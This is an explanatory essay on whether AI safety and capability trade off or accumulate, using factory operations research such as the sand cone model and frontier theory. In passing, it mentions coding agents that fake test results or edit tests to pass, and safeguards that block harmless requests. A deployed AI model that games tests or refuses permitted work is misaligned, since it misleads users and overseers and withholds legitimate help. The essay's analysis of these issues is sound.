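# Do Safety and Capability Trade Off or Accumulate in AI Development?

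## What it means for safety and capability to trade off or accumulate

An AI system's capability is how well it does the tasks people set it, and its safety is how little harm it does. Harm takes many forms, so in practice safety is divided into measurable safety properties, such as how often a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon or how rarely a coding agent fakes its test results. People in the field disagree about how safety and capability relate. Some expect each gain in safety to reduce capability, so that a careful developer ends up with a weaker product than a careless rival. Others expect that developers can build one on the other, in which case it may also matter which comes first.

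Since the 1960s, researchers who study factories have argued about whether a plant can improve quality, delivery, flexibility and cost together or must give up some of one to get more of another. The AI debate raises the same question about safety and capability, and can borrow much of the factory researchers' vocabulary.

### Four claims that people run together

"Safety and capability go together" can mean any of several things, and so can "safety and capability conflict". Four claims need separating:

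- Correlation: across many systems, the more capable ones also tend to score as safer, or as less safe.
- Trade-off: in one given system, a measure that improves a safety property lowers capability.
- Accumulation: a gain in one makes a gain in the other easier to get, or makes it last longer.
- Sequence: building the same properties in one order gives a better result than building them in another.

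Each claim needs different evidence. A table of scores is enough to establish a correlation. Showing a trade-off requires comparing one system with and without the safety measure. Accumulation would occur over time, so showing it requires measurements from more than one point in time. The sequence claim needs at least two runs with the same ingredients in different orders.

One claim about safety and capability does not imply another. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 language models by attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests a model complies with. The three safest were all reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The paper also warns that post-training, the late phase in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant, may systematically degrade safety. These findings are compatible because the ranking compares different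 models, while the warning concerns what happens to one model as its developer keeps training it.

Accumulation can also work in only one direction. Ferdows and De Meyer (1990), in *Lasting Improvements in Manufacturing Performance*, point out that investment in quality often lowers a factory's costs, whereas cutting costs does not seem to raise quality. If that is right, the order of improvements matters, and they propose a sand cone model in which factories work on quality first and cost last.

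### The frontier and slack

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing time for the last phase of training and divides them between training the model on tasks and training it to refuse dangerous requests. Before this phase, the model solves 40% of test tasks and refuses 50% of dangerous requests. Each unit adds half a percentage point to the score it is spent on. These invented numbers are enough to show four different situations.

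| Situation | Units on tasks | Units on refusals | Units wasted | Tasks solved | Dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some training data is useless | 50 | 30 | 20 | 65% | 65% |
| Developer removes the waste | 60 | 40 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Developer wants more refusals | 50 | 50 | 0 | 65% | 75% |
| New method doubles the effect of refusal practice | 70 | 30 | 0 | 75% | 80% |

With no waste, the two scores always add up to 140. That line is the frontier, the set of best combinations attainable with the given methods and resources. The developer in the top row is below the frontier, and the distance between them is slack. Using up the slack raises both scores at once. Once the developer reaches the frontier, gaining five points on refusals means losing five on tasks. The new method moves the frontier, so both scores can rise again. A smaller trade-off remains, because gaining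 ten points on refusals on the new frontier still means losing five on tasks.

An outsider usually sees only the two right-hand columns, where the moves from 65/65 to 70/70 and from 70/70 to 75/80 look alike, and both look like evidence against a trade-off. But the waste can run out, and then safety and capability stop rising together unless somebody invents something.

*SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, gives the same picture in symbols. On the frontier, any rise in task quality $Q$ requires more drift away from the system's original alignment. Points inside are "dominated": some other attainable point is better on one count and no worse on the other. The paper also defines a price, the capability alignment ratio

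$$\text{CAR}_c = \frac{Q_c - Q_0}{\text{GDI}_c},$$

the gain in quality by cycle $c$ divided by the drift accumulated so far. A high ratio means cheap progress. The ratio alone doesn't reveal whether still cheaper progress was possible, and that is what someone would need to know to tell slack from a frontier.

In real models, safety and capability can move in opposite directions, improve together or worsen together. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested SafeLoRA, a version of a common compute-efficient fine-tuning method designed to preserve a model's safety training while it learns something new. SafeLoRA made two Llama models safer but less accurate on all four training datasets. It improved both safety and accuracy in Qwen models trained on grade-school mathematics, but worsened both in one Qwen model trained on science questions. The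 Llama results look like movement along a frontier and the mathematics result looks like slack, although the paper aimed only to show how much outcomes vary, not to locate a frontier.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that may move the frontier. Li and colleagues argue that safety depends on a small part of what a model writes, so training should change only that part. They make a "teacher" by pushing the model's internal activations in a safer direction, use it to pick out the safety-relevant tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time), and train the model to imitate the teacher on those tokens alone. The method needs 100 harmful examples, less than 1% of the data that earlier methods used. They report strong results on seven safety benchmarks and a smaller but nonzero loss of capability, which they describe as "minimal degradation" on five benchmarks.

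### Skinner's factories and Schmenner and Swink's frontiers

This way of thinking goes back to Wickham Skinner of Harvard Business School, who wrote in a 1969 article that "a production system inevitably involves trade-offs and compromises" (quoted in strategy+business' *An Essential Step for Corporate Strategy*). Later writers settled on four performance dimensions: cost efficiency, quality, dependability and flexibility. As Ferdows and De Meyer restate the theory, a factory already running at the standard of its industry can't be expected to improve two of these at once. It can do so only if it has slack, and their examples of slack are a poor layout, obsolete machinery, bad suppliers and the wrong scale of production.

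A trade-off is usually pictured as a seesaw. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Trade-off Models* includes a suggestion from Nigel Slack, a professor of operations, to raise the pivot instead of tipping the seesaw, so that both ends go up. The pivot corresponds to the new training method in the table above.

By the 1980s, Japanese manufacturers seemed to be beating their competitors on several dimensions at once, contrary to Skinner's model. Some writers concluded that trade-offs don't exist. In *On theory in operations management*, Schmenner and Swink (1998) tried to reconcile the two views with their theory of performance frontiers. Nand and ONeill (2022), in *Examining Strategy Improvements in Hospitals*, quote their definition of a frontier as "the maximum performance that can be achieved" by a unit under given operating choices. The asset frontier reflects what the company has invested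 in, and the operating frontier reflects what it can do with those assets. Units close to the asset frontier should face trade-offs, while units far from it should be able to improve on several dimensions at once. Better ways of working push the operating frontier outwards. For an AI developer, the assets would be chips, data and a trained base model, and the operating choices would be the training recipe and the safeguards around the finished product.

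The theory makes a testable prediction, provided somebody can measure distance from a frontier, and that turns out to be the hard part. Nand and ONeill tried it on 17 large Australian public hospitals from 2011 to 2016. They took cost per weighted unit of hospital activity as the measure of efficiency and bloodstream infections as the measure of quality. For closeness to the frontier they used the share of emergency patients whom a hospital treated on time, $h$, and computed

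$$d_{it} = \frac{h^{\max}_t - h_{it}}{h^{\max}_t - h^{\min}_t},$$

where the maximum and minimum are the highest and lowest values in the comparison group up to year $t$. A hospital at the maximum has distance 0. Hospitals near the frontier showed a trade-off involving cost, and those further away tended to improve on both counts, as the theory predicts. But a hospital might treat patients on time because it has spare staff, which would put it far from its limit and not close to it. The analysis also left out every year in which a hospital got worse on both measures.

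So the theory is useful for organising the question, but it has less support than its tidiness suggests. *Impact pathways*, a later article on how operations develop, reports that scholars no longer think either the trade-off or the cumulative model holds everywhere, and that theories in this area still lack robust confirmation.

### The constraint argument

One short argument says that safety can never be better than free. Let $A$ be everything an AI system could do about some task, let $S$ be the safe part of $A$, and let $U(a)$ measure how far action $a$ achieves the goal. Then

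$$\max_{a \in S} U(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} U(a),$$

because the best safe action is also a member of $A$. Taking options away can't improve the best option. The two sides are equal exactly when one of the best actions overall happens to be safe.

That much is a theorem, but a weak one, because it allows the loss to be zero. A forum post, *There’s probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, makes the stronger claim that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. The post gives no proof, only the expectation that the claim would be true under suitable definitions. A commenter objected that this omits the most important feature, a threshold of capability below which every agent is essentially safe. In the notation above, a weak system has hardly any dangerous options, so $S$ is nearly all of $A$ and the restriction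 loses almost nothing. The loss can grow as the system becomes able to do more.

In some cases, making a model safer clearly makes it less useful. If a toxicologist and a poisoner type the same question and the model can't tell them apart, it can't withhold the answer from the poisoner without also withholding it from the toxicologist. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) reviews formal work on such problems. Glukhov and colleagues (2025), for instance, studied attackers who infer forbidden information from a model's responses without attacking the model directly, and showed that defences against them have to trade usefulness for safety. Wolf and colleagues (2023) found that making a bad behaviour rarer, without removing it completely, leaves a model open to adversarial prompts. That pushes developers towards stricter limits, which block more harmless requests.

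The main reply to the trade-off argument is that the inequality compares two maxima, and real systems reach neither. Training finds a decent point in $A$, and a safety measure may well lead to a better one. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post written from inside OpenAI, gives the example of InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Human judges preferred InstructGPT's output to that of the original even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The original model had learned a great deal but hadn't been trained to use it to help people. (The comparison leaves out content restrictions, which might have reduced performance.) This reply is valid but limited, because it depends on the gap between the point training finds and the best point in $A$, and that gap shrinks as training methods improve.

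The other reply is that the answer depends on what $U$ measures. A coding agent that has to make a failing program pass its tests can either repair the program or edit the tests. A rule against cheating removes an easy way to score if $U$ counts passed tests, but it removes nothing of value if $U$ counts working programs, because the user has no use for edited tests. People who pay for a system generally want it to produce work they can use, so reliability should count as part of usefulness. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* calls commercially profitable safety an "alignment windfall" and gives the example of Volvo, which for decades used crumple zones and airbags to sell its cars.

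This second reply works well for not cheating, since cheating hurts the user, but badly for refusing dangerous requests, since the person asking gets less and the benefit goes to strangers. The OpenAI post describes how the image generator DALL·E 2 launched with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and attracted more users. The post also acknowledges other differences between the products, so the safeguards may not be why DALL·E 2 attracted fewer users.

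### When safety enters training

Developers train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge amount of general text. Mid-training continues on a smaller set of selected data. Post-training teaches it to behave as an assistant. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists the post-training steps that OpenAI and others followed in the early 2020s. Staff collected prompts and example answers and trained the model on them. They also collected comparisons between pairs of answers, trained a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and used reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the second scored highly. People then evaluated the result.

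Reasoning models go through more training than chat models. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that reasoning models have much the same structure as chat models and that developers build them on top of finished chat models. The additional training may use long worked solutions, preferences between answers, or rewards from a simple program that checks whether the answer is correct. A model can thus receive safety training as a chat model and then more capability training, so "capability first, then safety" is too simple a description of current practice.

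Most safety training happens in post-training, according to *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), and the paper describes one way in which a loss of capability can follow. Every training step changes the model's parameters in some direction. If the direction that makes refusals more likely overlaps with directions that support, say, arithmetic, then the step disturbs the arithmetic. The paper's remedy is to estimate the directions that matter for general abilities and to subtract from each safety step $g$ the part that lies along them:

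$$g' = g - Pg,$$

where $P$ is the projection onto those directions. A small enough step along $g'$ leaves the protected abilities roughly as they were. Abilities outside the estimated directions get no protection, and the paper reports a better trade-off, not the end of one.

### Three meanings of "alignment tax"

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is what developers give up to make an AI system safer than it would otherwise be. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes two extremes: with no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and with the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness. Between these extremes, the term covers three kinds of loss, which the OpenAI post separates.

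Lost performance is the most familiar. A model scores $Z$ on some task before alignment and less than $Z$ after it. The post proposes expressing the loss as the additional computing needed to win the score back. If the safer model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it does 30% more work. (The post gives 40% for this case, which would be right if the four attempts came on top of a first one.)

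Money is another, and it pays for researchers, human labellers and computing. The post's rough guess for InstructGPT is 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. There is also the time taken by the steps after pretraining, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once OpenAI could reuse data and code.

A method's safety tax can be small by one measure and large by another, and which measure matters depends on the use. The post suggests that in a competitive market, even a 10% performance tax might drive customers away. A much larger tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do safety research. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer could afford. The researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes finding ways to pay the tax, which means moving along the frontier, from finding ways to lower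 it, which means pushing the frontier outwards.

### A model, a developer or the whole field

All of these questions change with the unit of analysis. Sarmiento, Sarkis and Byrne (2010), in *Manufacturing capabilities and performance*, criticize their own field on this point, arguing that a test of the trade-off model has to use the same level of analysis as the theory.

Comparing developers can hide a trade-off that each of them faces. The invented developer from the table, with 100 units of computing time, reaches 70% on tasks and 70% on refusals. A second developer with 140 units, using the original methods without waste, can reach 80% on both. Its model is both more capable and safer, but within each company, every additional point on refusals still means one point less on tasks. Safety and capability correlate across the two developers only because one has more computing time.

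For a single model, the question is whether a safety measure changes its capability scores. For a developer, time and money matter too. Safety work can slow a company down even when it leaves the model's scores unchanged, and it can earn customers' trust even when it lowers them. Across the field, competition also matters. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* cites Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) for the point that nobody can settle such trade-offs one system at a time without considering the incentives of the companies that build them. For example, customers might leave a developer whose safety measures make its model perform worse, but they would have no reason to switch to a rival if a common standard imposed the same loss on the rival's model.

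## The 1988 factory survey behind the sand cone model

The best-known version of the sequence claim comes from manufacturing. According to the sand cone model, a factory that works on quality first can later cut its costs without giving anything up, and will keep the savings longer than a factory that started with cost cutting. An AI developer who hopes that early safety work will make later capability gains easier is making the same kind of claim. Ferdows and De Meyer supported the model with a survey of European manufacturers, but the survey is weak evidence for it.

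### Nakane's order and the sand cone

Jinichiro Nakane of Waseda University in Tokyo had proposed an order in 1986, drawing on his experience of Japanese companies and a survey of them. His order was quality, dependability (mainly delivering on time), cost and then flexibility. De Meyer, Nakane and colleagues (1989) write in *Flexibility* that a company needs a minimum level of quality before it can offer dependability, a minimum level of both before it can be cost-efficient, and a minimum level of all three before it can be flexible. Nakane warned that companies that try to be flexible without the other three "get a chaos condition and end tragically".

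The evidence for this order was indirect. In 1986, 214 Japanese manufacturers answered a yearly survey that Waseda ran with two other business schools. They ranked low prices as their first priority, rapid design changes second and consistent quality third. European and North American manufacturers put consistent quality first and flexibility near the bottom. De Meyer and colleagues inferred that the Japanese manufacturers had already reached an adequate level of quality and turned to other priorities. They may be right, but the Japanese manufacturers had also put low prices first in each of the three previous years, and producing to high quality standards was still their biggest worry. The surveys therefore didn't show manufacturers moving from one step to the next.

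Ferdows and De Meyer kept Nakane's first two steps and swapped the last two, giving the order quality, dependability, speed, cost. They measure flexibility by speed, meaning how fast a factory can respond to a new product or a change in volume. They put cost last because they think lasting savings come from work on the other three.

The sand in the model stands for managers' effort and resources, and a taller cone needs a wider base. A factory starts with quality, then adds dependability, speed and finally cost, while its efforts on the earlier layers keep growing. To cut costs further, it has to enlarge every layer again, even if its quality is already high. This is the main difference from Nakane's minimum levels, which a company can pass and leave behind. Ferdows and De Meyer suggest that cutting costs by 10% might take a 15% improvement in speed, 25% in dependability and 40% in quality.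 They made up these numbers to show the shape of the cone and did not test them in the survey.

They base the order on what a company learns at each stage. By working on quality, people learn to attend to details, understand the production process and try out improvements. Work on dependability then exposes gaps in that understanding, and work on speed produces more ideas for closing them. By the time managers turn to costs directly, the company has dealt with much of what drives costs up. A company that starts with costs may learn very little, because it can report savings without running its factories any better, for instance by outsourcing, cutting overheads temporarily or changing its accounting.

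In the doctoral thesis *Performance Trade-Offs in Manufacturing Plants*, Mapes (2002) objects that Ferdows and De Meyer give no theoretical reason why their approach should produce more lasting results than others. This seems a little harsh, since the argument about learning is such a reason. But that argument doesn't establish the particular order, because a factory might learn just as much about its process by trying to deliver on time.

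### What the survey measured

The 1988 questionnaire went to 850 large European manufacturers, of which 187 replied and 167 answered the questions about performance. Managers gave their impression of the level of eight indicators at the end of 1987, with 1985 set at 100. On average they put quality (how well products matched their specifications) at 109, on-time delivery at 108, speed of developing new products at 106 and unit production cost at 100. They also picked, from a list of 39 improvement programmes, those they had greatly emphasised in the previous year.

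All the performance data are perceptions, and they cover a single two-year interval. They can't show which improvement came first or whether any of them lasted beyond 1987, although the model is about both. Also, only 20% of respondents answered for a single plant, while 41% answered for a division or group and 39% for an entire company. A company could therefore report gains in both quality and cost because one factory had improved quality while another had cut costs.

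Ferdows and De Meyer also had to assume that most of these companies had no slack in 1985. The trade-off theory allows a company with slack to improve on several performance dimensions at once, so such improvement is evidence against the theory only if the company had none. They justified the assumption by noting that the respondents were mostly large and successful, with an average pre-tax return on assets of 16.4%.

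Success doesn't show that a company lacks slack, though, since a market leader can tolerate some waste. In the 1986 round of the same survey, European manufacturers listed high inventories and an inability to deliver on time among their ten main concerns. De Meyer, Ferdows and their colleagues also repeat an earlier conclusion that Europeans were trying to overcome deficiencies relative to Japanese manufacturers. Companies in that position probably had room to improve on several dimensions at once.

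### What the 62% figure can show

To test the trade-off theory, Ferdows and De Meyer chose four indicators: quality, on-time delivery, development speed and unit production cost. They took the theory to imply that companies improving on only one indicator would be the largest group, followed by those improving on two, and so on. But 102 companies, or 62%, had improved on more than one. Ferdows and De Meyer concluded that the trade-off theory needed modifying.

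A share of 62% sounds high, but it needs comparing with what would happen if the four indicators had nothing to do with one another. Mapes tabulates how many companies improved on none, one, two, three and four of them. From those shares, the average company improved on about 1.82 of the four, which is the same as each indicator improving with probability 0.455. If the four were independent, the share of companies improving on at least two would be (author's calculation)

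$$1 - 0.545^4 - 4 \times 0.455 \times 0.545^3 = 1 - 0.088 - 0.295 = 0.617,$$

or about 62%. The rest of the distribution matches nearly as well:

| Indicators improved | Companies in the survey | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 9% |
| One | 25% | 29% |
| Two | 40% | 37% |
| Three | 18% | 21% |
| Four | 4% | 4% |

(The survey column adds up to 96%. Leaving out the missing 4% would raise the 62% to about 65%, a difference well within sampling error.)

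If improvements accumulated, more companies than expected would be at the two ends of this table, improving on nearly everything or nearly nothing, whereas if improvements traded off, more would be in the middle. Neither pattern appears, so the 62% is evidence for neither accumulation nor a trade-off. The four indicators could still be related, because the calculation gives all four the same probability and ignores the size of each change, and accumulation in some companies could cancel out trade-offs in others.

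A deeper flaw in the original test is that it mostly measures how common improvement was in those years. With four independent indicators, companies improving on exactly one outnumber those improving on exactly two only if each indicator improves with probability below 0.4. In a worse period, when each had a 30% chance of improving, 41% of companies would improve on exactly one and 26% on exactly two. The same reasoning would then have supported the trade-off theory, even though the indicators were still unrelated.

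Mapes also compared the survey with what would be expected if improvements on each indicator were independent, and found evidence of trade-offs. The difference comes from how Mapes estimated the share of companies improving on each indicator. Mapes used the published averages and spreads, assumed that the answers followed a bell curve, and got 70% for quality, 68% for delivery, 62% for development speed and 50% for cost. With those shares, independence would mean that about 85% of companies improved on two or more indicators, far above the actual 62%.

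But those four shares add up to 2.5 improvements per company, and the actual average was about 1.8. Trade-offs can't explain that gap, because the average number of improvements equals the sum of the four shares however the indicators are related. The estimated shares must be too high, perhaps because many managers reported no change while a few reported very large gains. The evidence for trade-offs relied on those estimates, so it disappears too.

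Correlations are more informative because they use the size of each change. The correlation between quality and unit cost was 0.04, which is close to zero. With 167 companies, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.19 (author's calculation), so a strong relationship in either direction is unlikely. This result fits poorly both with a model in which quality is the foundation of low cost and with the view that higher quality raises costs.

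The other three performance dimensions tended to improve together. Quality had a correlation of 0.17 with on-time delivery and 0.19 with development speed, and those two had a correlation of 0.29 with each other. All three correlations were statistically significant, whereas none of the three involving unit cost was. This fits the idea that the lower layers of the cone support one another, but the relationships are weak, and managers who were generally optimistic about their companies would have produced the same pattern by rating them higher on everything.

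### Which programmes went with which gains

The sand cone model also predicts that improvement programmes aimed at quality should be associated with gains on the most indicators, those aimed at dependability with gains on somewhat fewer, and those aimed at cost with gains in cost alone.

To test this, Ferdows and De Meyer split the companies into two groups on each of the eight indicators. For quality, they compared companies above the average of 109 with companies at 100 or below, leaving out those in between. They then looked for programmes that one group had emphasised significantly more than the other.

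Companies that had improved more than average on quality, on-time delivery, development speed or inventory turnover had put more emphasis on zero-defect programmes, which try to eliminate all faults instead of accepting a certain rate of them. No other programme was associated with gains on as many indicators. Statistical control of the production process was associated with gains in quality and unit cost, and programmes to improve suppliers' quality were associated with gains in quality and development speed.

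Other results fit the model less well. Zero-defect programmes were not associated with lower unit costs or overheads, which the model predicts as eventual gains. Quality circles, in which groups of workers meet to solve problems, were associated only with better quality. Value analysis, a way of redesigning products that companies usually adopt to save money, was associated with better quality, faster development and lower overheads. The model suggests that a cost programme would affect only costs, but value analysis was linked to gains on three indicators, more than any quality programme except zero defects.

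The hardest case is giving workers more responsibility for planning. Companies that did well on quality and on-time delivery had emphasised it more, but so had companies that did badly on unit cost. This looks like a trade-off. Ferdows and De Meyer suggest instead that the benefits need time to move up the cone, and that costs will fall later. They may be right, but a survey covering one interval can't show whether the higher costs are temporary.

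It is also hard to know how many of these patterns are real. Eight indicators and 39 programmes make 312 comparisons, so a 5% significance level would produce about 16 differences by chance even if no programme had any effect (author's calculation). The paper lists 40. Some of the associations are probably genuine, then, but a good number may not be, and nothing in the data marks out which. (Worker safety was one of the 39 programmes and appears nowhere among the 40 differences. Given the design, that says little about whether it helped.)

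The timing also makes cause and effect uncertain. Managers reported the programmes they had emphasised in the previous year, but the performance changes went back to 1985, so some of the gains may have come before the emphasis. Ferdows and De Meyer acknowledge that they found only associations and that a company might adopt a programme because of its own performance, but they think it reasonable to assume that the programmes were at least partly responsible for the changes. De Meyer and Ferdows (1990) had been more cautious a few months earlier in *Influence of manufacturing improvement programmes on performance*. Using the same survey series, they concluded that individual programmes have no simple cause-and-effect relationship with performance, and that some programmes harm performance at first and can improve it later.

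### The order that didn't appear

Another analysis came closest to testing the sequence claim. Ferdows and De Meyer took the 102 companies that had improved on at least two of the four indicators and counted how many had improved on each one. Under the sand cone model, quality should have improved most often, followed by delivery, speed and cost, but cost and delivery both improved more often than quality.

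The average changes seem to fit the model better. Quality rose by 9%, on-time delivery by 8% and development speed by 6%, while unit cost stayed level, which is the order the model predicts. But the difference between 9% and 8% is smaller than the sampling error, and a percentage point of perceived quality isn't comparable with a percentage point of cost. The averages also don't show which improvement came first.

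Ferdows and De Meyer offer two explanations for the unexpected order. The companies may have been using up slack and catching up with global standards, in which case they could improve in any order. Or, if they had no slack, many of their improvements may have been shallow and unlikely to last. The first explanation contradicts the assumption of no slack, which Ferdows and De Meyer had used to reject the trade-off theory. If the companies had slack, the 62% figure isn't evidence against that theory. The second explanation is consistent with the assumption but depends on a prediction about the years after 1987, for which Ferdows and De Meyer had no data.

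These explanations would let the model fit almost any result the survey could have produced. If quality and cost had improved together, that would have counted as accumulation. If quality improved but cost didn't, the explanation is that the savings are still to come. If cost improved but quality didn't, either the company had slack or the savings won't last. The trade-off theory is similarly hard to refute, because its defenders can always attribute a simultaneous improvement to slack or suppose that something the survey didn't measure got worse.

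This is mostly a problem with the survey, because some of the model's claims could turn out false. Ferdows and De Meyer say that a company is on the right track only if no earlier dimension gets worse or stagnates when a later one improves. They also predict that, of two companies that both introduce products faster, one with better quality but higher costs is building more lasting strengths than one with lower costs but worse quality. Somebody could check this by measuring slack at the start, deciding in advance how many years the savings may take to arrive, and following both kinds of company long enough to see whose gains last. If factories without slack cut costs first and kept both the savings and their quality for a decade, that would be strong evidence against the model.

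A study like that needs repeated measurements of the same factories. *Building factory fitness* (Ferdows and Thurnheer, 2011) later used such data from 42 aluminium factories over 15 years, with a modified sequence that starts with safety.

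## How later studies tested the order of improvement

The 1988 survey couldn't show which improvements came first, and over the next three decades other researchers tried to establish the order. They questioned managers of high-tech companies, Ghanaian firms and Thai food and electronics plants, among others, and used increasingly elaborate statistics. Their findings disagree. A more basic problem is that most of the studies were cross-sectional, comparing many plants at one time, whereas the sequence claim is about what happens to a plant over years.

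### Correlation and regression

The simplest test is whether plants that do well on one performance dimension also do well on the others. Mapes ranked plants from the UK Best Factory Awards database within their own industries and found that those with consistent quality also tended to rank high on reliable delivery, fast delivery, new products and added value per employee. Amoako-Gyampah and Meredith (2007), in *Examining cumulative capabilities in a developing economy*, used correlations and regressions on data from 126 manufacturing firms in Ghana and found no trade-offs between quality, delivery, flexibility and cost. They also concluded that cost came second, after quality, whereas the sand cone model puts it last. They suggest that Ghana's economic conditions explain the difference.

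These results are evidence against a general trade-off across plants, but they can't establish an order. To see why, suppose that better quality causes better delivery with a strength of 0.5, and that better delivery causes lower costs with a strength of 0.4. The strengths are in standard deviations, so a plant that is one standard deviation better on quality is, on average, half a standard deviation better on delivery. Low cost counts as a good score. If quality affects cost only through delivery, the correlation between quality and low cost is

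$$r_{QC} = r_{QD} \times r_{DC} = 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2.$$

A researcher who surveys these plants will find correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The reverse chain would produce the same three correlations. If lower costs free up money for better delivery, with a strength of 0.4, and better delivery leads to better quality, with a strength of 0.5, then the correlation between low cost and quality is 0.4 × 0.5, which is again 0.2. The correlations would also be the same if delivery came first and improved the other two separately. A larger sample wouldn't help the researcher identify the right order, because all three orders produce identical correlations even with perfect measurement.

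Correlations can show which dimension is in the middle of the chain. If quality were in the middle, the correlation between delivery and low cost would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but it is 0.4. So a survey can rule out some orders. But the correlations don't show which end to start from, which is what managers want to learn from the sand cone model.

Regression has the same limitation. A researcher who predicts cost from quality assumes that quality is the cause, but could use the same data to predict quality from cost.

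The results also depend on which plants are compared. *Impact pathways* lists a study by Safizadeh and colleagues (2000) that accounted for each plant's type of production process. Low cost and customisation traded off strongly between plants with different processes, but the trade-off could change or disappear once the process was in place. This fits Schmenner and Swink's theory fairly well. Choosing a process means choosing assets, and a plant that chooses a high-volume line gives up some customisation. After that, it may be able to improve on both for years.

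### What averages hide

Rosenzweig and Easton (2010), in *Tradeoffs in Manufacturing?*, combined two decades of research and found that manufacturers, on average, do not report trade-offs among quality, delivery, flexibility and cost. The result varied with how researchers had defined their variables, whether plants had introduced improvement programmes, and the unit of analysis, such as a plant or a company.

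Most of this evidence is what managers report about their own plants. *Impact pathways* summarises the meta-analysis as finding trade-offs among managers' priorities and choices, but not among the performance levels that plants achieve. These findings are compatible, because a manager with one budget has to choose between a quality programme and a new machine this year, even if quality and cost both improve over the next five years. Rosenzweig and Easton also warn that cross-sectional designs limit what anyone can conclude from this literature, and they propose designs that would test trade-offs more directly.

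Another objection is that an average can miss a trade-off that affects only the best plants. In *Issues with the modelling of manufacturing performance*, Sarmiento (2010) used a thought experiment to argue that the usual ways of modelling high performance are too limited. *Zero-sum and frontier trade-offs* (2011) develops this point by distinguishing two kinds of trade-off. A zero-sum trade-off appears as a negative correlation across plants, while a frontier trade-off appears only after a plant has become fairly good at both things, and a correlation across all plants can easily hide it.

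Take six invented plants and score each for quality and cost efficiency:

| Plant | Quality | Cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 7 |
| E | 6 | 6 |
| F | 7 | 5 |

Quality and cost efficiency have a strong positive correlation (0.77) across all six plants, but among the best three, D, E and F, each extra point of quality comes with one point less of cost efficiency. A meta-analysis that pooled many such samples would find no trade-off, even though the managers of these three plants face one.

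The objection is a good one, but studying only the best performers can make a trade-off appear where none exists. Suppose quality and cost efficiency were unrelated, and a researcher kept only the plants with the highest combined scores. A plant with a mediocre quality score would be selected only if its cost-efficiency score was excellent, so the two scores would be negatively correlated among the selected plants. To find out whether a top plant faces a trade-off, a researcher has to track what happens to its costs when it raises its quality.

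### Path models

In path analysis, the researcher draws arrows between the performance dimensions, estimates the strength of each arrow, and checks how well the resulting model reproduces the observed correlations. Structural equation models also account for measurement error by treating quality, for instance, as a hidden variable that several survey questions each measure imperfectly.

Several path models support the sand cone order. Rosenzweig and Roth (2004), in *Towards a theory of competitive progression*, studied high-tech manufacturers and concluded that these companies, on average, acquire quality, reliable delivery, flexibility in volume and low cost cumulatively and in that order. They also linked each dimension to greater know-how and less wasted work, and through these to higher profits. This lends some support to Ferdows and De Meyer's argument that companies learn from each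 layer. Bortolotti, Danese and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging fitness and lean bundles to build the cumulative performance sand cone*, found support for the same order among 317 plants in ten countries, and alternative models didn't change their conclusion. They add a foundation below quality called fitness, which consists of staff practices, machine maintenance, a manufacturing strategy and good relationships with suppliers.

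Other researchers found different orders using the same kind of method. *A hybrid model of competitive capabilities* (Hallgren, Olhager and Schroeder, 2011) compared models using data from 211 plants in three industries and seven countries. In the best-fitting model, quality supported delivery, as in the sand cone, but cost efficiency and flexibility developed in parallel on top of both. Bortolotti and colleagues concede that the sand cone has had limited empirical support, and their table of earlier work includes a 2004 study by Flynn and Flynn that found the order differed substantially between countries.

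Researchers can use fit to distinguish some of these models. For example, if cost and flexibility both depend on delivery but not on each other, their correlation should be the product of their correlations with delivery. But the problem of the reversed chain remains. The simplest hybrid model has one arrow from quality to delivery, and one from delivery to each of cost and flexibility. It implies exactly the same correlations as a model in which cost comes first and improves delivery, which then improves quality and flexibility.

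### Two rival orders on the same data

Most of these studies tested only the order their theory predicted. Boon-itt and Wong (2016) make this criticism in *Empirical investigation of alternate cumulative capability models* and compare the sand cone order with its main rival, in which cost comes before flexibility. They contacted 1,708 Thai manufacturers of cars, electronics and food and got 368 usable responses. Each respondent rated a plant from 1 to 5 on 17 statements, such as "We provide on-time delivery to our customers".

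One of the cost statements is about offering a price as low as competitors' "with the same quality level". A plant that cuts its prices by cutting its quality can't truthfully agree with it, so the statement leaves out the trade-off Skinner had in mind.

All six correlations among the four dimensions were positive:

| | Quality | Delivery | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.54 | | |
| Flexibility | 0.35 | 0.29 | |
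| Low cost | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

A strict sand cone chain doesn't reproduce these correlations. If quality affected low cost only through delivery and then flexibility, the correlation between quality and low cost would be 0.54 × 0.29 × 0.46, or about 0.07 (author's calculation), but it was 0.29. A strict chain in the rival order similarly predicts too low a correlation between quality and flexibility. The plants don't fit the hybrid model especially well either, because flexibility and low cost are more strongly correlated with each other than either is with delivery.

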